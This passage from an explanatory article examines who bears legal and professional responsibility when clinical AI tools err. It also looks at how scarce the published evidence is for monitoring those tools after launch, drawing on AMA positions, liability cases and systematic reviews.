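The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding even the least popular decision reasonable. They rated decisions about a single invented patient and did not deliver verdicts. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American respondents for failing attention checks or not finishing.

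### Who pays when something goes wrong

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, said that physicians remain responsible for their decisions when they use AI and should be ready to explain why they followed the AI or departed from it. This is a professional standard and does not decide who pays damages, but it places responsibility on the physician, as the lawsuits do.

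The public seems to agree. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* sums up their argument as a "no-win" scenario in which physicians have to rely on opaque tools and are fully accountable for the results.

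Developers can also use the human reviewer as a legal defence. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screens for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract like this makes physicians responsible for the software's errors without giving them any new way to find those errors.

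In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require physicians to use a product that causes harm. It also wants vendors to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities.

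The AMA has an interest in shielding its members, but radiologists are divided. In a European survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI's errors, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Does anybody keep checking after launch?

If physicians can't be expected to notice a model getting worse, someone else has to monitor it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

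Yesil then writes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which goes further than the finding. A hospital committee may review its AI tools every month without any researcher mentioning it in a paper, especially a paper about how the tool was built. Yesil does not name the review's authors or journal, so readers cannot easily check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as a formal mechanism.

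The lack of any reported formal mechanism in the 12 studies is weak evidence that hospitals don't have them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 30% of hospitals that use clinical AI have a formal mechanism, and a third of the studies from those hospitals mention it. Each study then has a 10% chance of reporting one, and the chance that none of the 12 does is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Even if every study had reported every mechanism, and the 12 were a random sample, up to about 22% of deployments could still have one.

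Two larger reviews from 2026 support a more careful version of the claim. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 earlier reviews. The earlier reviews consistently recommended monitoring after launch, but agreed little on how to do it, how bad the results should get before somebody acts, or what that person should do. There was little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

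In July, the same group looked for the underlying studies and found only 18 that met their criteria (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*). Only some of these monitored a system that was guiding care. The direct evidence came mostly from rich countries and was skewed towards radiology. Monitoring was more useful when it included feedback from users and when somebody had a clear way to correct the problems it revealed.

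The two reviews are not fully independent, since they share several authors and searched the same four databases up to the same day. The July review also did not systematically search vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, where much of the monitoring is likely to be recorded. It therefore shows only that published evidence is scarce. This is itself a problem because hospitals can't learn from monitoring that nobody describes.

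Some checking does happen. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes an NHS organisation that studied disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection system while the system was in use, then used what it learned to write a checklist for later projects. This is close to the override tracking that the 2011 bank guidance recommended.

Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Here too, some manufacturers may have run studies they did not register or publish, so the title slightly overstates the finding.

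### Responsibility for what each party can see

There are good reasons to hold the expert responsible. The physician is often the last person who can stop a wrong recommendation and the only one who has examined the patient. An injured patient can also hold an identifiable person to account, whereas a hospital, a vendor and a data supplier might each blame the others. A physician with complete legal protection would have less reason to check carefully. The AMA's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a physician who accepts a recommendation without reading it is probably not using the product as intended.

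The case for sharing responsibility is that physicians are not in a position to see many faults. The AMA gives the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. Similarly, call screeners in Allegheny County could find a family's missing history in the records, but only the county could fix the queries that had dropped it. Holding reviewers liable for such faults would not make them better at finding them, and would give the organisation that could find these faults less reason to look.

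Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates legal liability from professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight, which makes it easier to divide the work. A physician can be accountable for ignoring a symptom that contradicts the AI, while the hospital is accountable for giving reviewers enough time and for tracking how often they disagree with the AI. The developer is best placed to notice a fault that appears only a few times at each of many hospitals. The EU AI Act divides duties in roughly this way, although it covers who must enable the review much more fully than who pays when the review fails.

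In the United States, institutions disagree about who should monitor medical AI. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions are understandable, but if both prevail, a slow decline in a model's performance may go unnoticed unless individual physicians happen to detect it.

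Hospitals would benefit from monitoring their AI even where no law requires it. A hospital that records how often its AI raises false alarms can tell when the tool is getting worse. Its radiologists could also show the figures to a jury. Mock jurors who saw such figures were less inclined to blame a radiologist for disagreeing with the AI.
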